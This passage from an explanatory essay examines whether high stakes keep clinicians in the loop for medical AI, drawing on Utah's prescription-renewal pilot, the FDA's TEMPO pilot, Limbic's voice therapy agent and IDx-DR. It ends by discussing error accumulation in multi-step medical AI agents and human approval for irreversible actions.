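Utah has gone further with prescriptions, starting a pilot in January 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews them autonomously, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026). A renewal has lower stakes than a new prescription, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But the patient's kidney function may have worsened, or another doctor may have added a medicine that interacts with the drug. The risk depends on whether the software checks for such changes.

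The FDA's TEMPO pilot takes almost the opposite approach. Participating companies can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect data from real patients. The agency expects them to seek authorization eventually. The devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient care, and the FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* excludes those with the potential for serious risk. The agency plans to admit up to 40 companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, and had chosen four by August 2026.

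One of the four is Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians oversee the service. Some people with depression become suicidal, so the stakes may be higher than the pilot's rules imply.

The TEMPO pilot doesn't fit well with the claim that higher stakes keep humans in the loop. It requires a supervising clinician for devices without serious risk, because the companies haven't yet shown how well the devices work. IDx-DR, which was cleared to work without clinician review, could miss a blinding disease, but its maker had measured how often. In these cases, at least, clinician supervision makes up for missing evidence more than for high stakes.

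### Does the claim survive?

The claim that higher stakes more surely keep humans in the loop is false as a general rule, because there are a few clear exceptions. The FDA and European certifiers have let software clear people who may have cancer or a blinding disease, and patients take insulin doses that no clinician has individually approved. Meanwhile, software with smaller risks often has to leave the decision to a clinician.

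A more careful version of the claim fits these cases better. Under this version, a person will review each result when a likely error would do serious harm before anyone could correct it and patients already have access to someone better than the AI. That is consistent with specialists still reviewing results in stroke detection but not being needed for retinal screening. It can also fit the insulin apps, because the limits on each change make a large error less likely.

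This version can explain almost anything after the fact. If regulators approve an autonomous product, a defender can always find some part of the stakes that turned out to be low. To be useful, it has to make predictions before regulators decide. It predicts, for example, that they will not soon let software alone clear the brain scans of people with stroke symptoms, and that rule-out reading will spread first where readers are scarce and misses are rare. It also does not easily explain why the United States and Europe differ over mammograms, where professional interests and existing legal categories probably matter as much as harm to patients.

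Autonomous diagnosis may also be too small a field to test the claim. Clinics seldom use the retinal systems, and Vara's certificate is only three months old. If the claim is about what most patients will experience, years of human reading support it, even though the law allows autonomous diagnosis. But low sales of an eye exam that pays less than $50 are weak evidence that people insist on human review. The field so far shows that high stakes don't rule out autonomy, but not how common autonomy will become.

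The evidence suggests that stakes are one of several influences on whether a human stays in the loop. Whether the maker can measure the AI's error rate beforehand and whether a competent person is available to do the work instead each seem to matter at least as much.

### From eye exams to AI agents

An *AI agent* is software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often using other programs. A medical agent might read a patient's record, ask questions, order a blood test and change a prescription. Retinal screening is poor evidence about such agents, because they lack most of the features that made IDx-DR testable.

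IDx-DR makes one decision about one disease, while an agent may make dozens of decisions, and its errors can accumulate. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, an agent would complete a 20-step task without error 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. The real rates could be higher, because agents can detect and correct some mistakes, or lower, if one early misunderstanding spoils every later step.

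The company behind an agent may not control the model inside it. IDx locked its algorithm before the trial, but when a company builds on another firm's language model, that firm may change the model without the company's involvement. In its discussion paper, the FDA raises this problem and suggests that model developers could give it confidential information about updates, but this would be voluntary.

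The FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for agents, and some may not count as medical devices, according to Covington. The agency does suggest testing whether agents recognise when a tool has failed and whether they stop for a human before taking an action that can't be undone. Human approval would then depend on whether an action is reversible, which is one part of the stakes, and wouldn't be needed for everything the agent does. For instance, an agent could book an eye appointment alone but would have to wait for a doctor before starting clot-dissolving treatment.

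UpDoc's design suggests that developers could also limit an agent by letting the language model hold the conversation while simpler software with fixed limits controls the dose. They can test that software much as IDx tested its algorithm. This works only where someone can write the rules for safe treatment in advance, as doctors can for many insulin adjustments. Nobody can write such rules for an unexplained illness, and an agent that worked on one without supervision would need a kind of evidence that no maker of an autonomous diagnostic system has yet had to produce.
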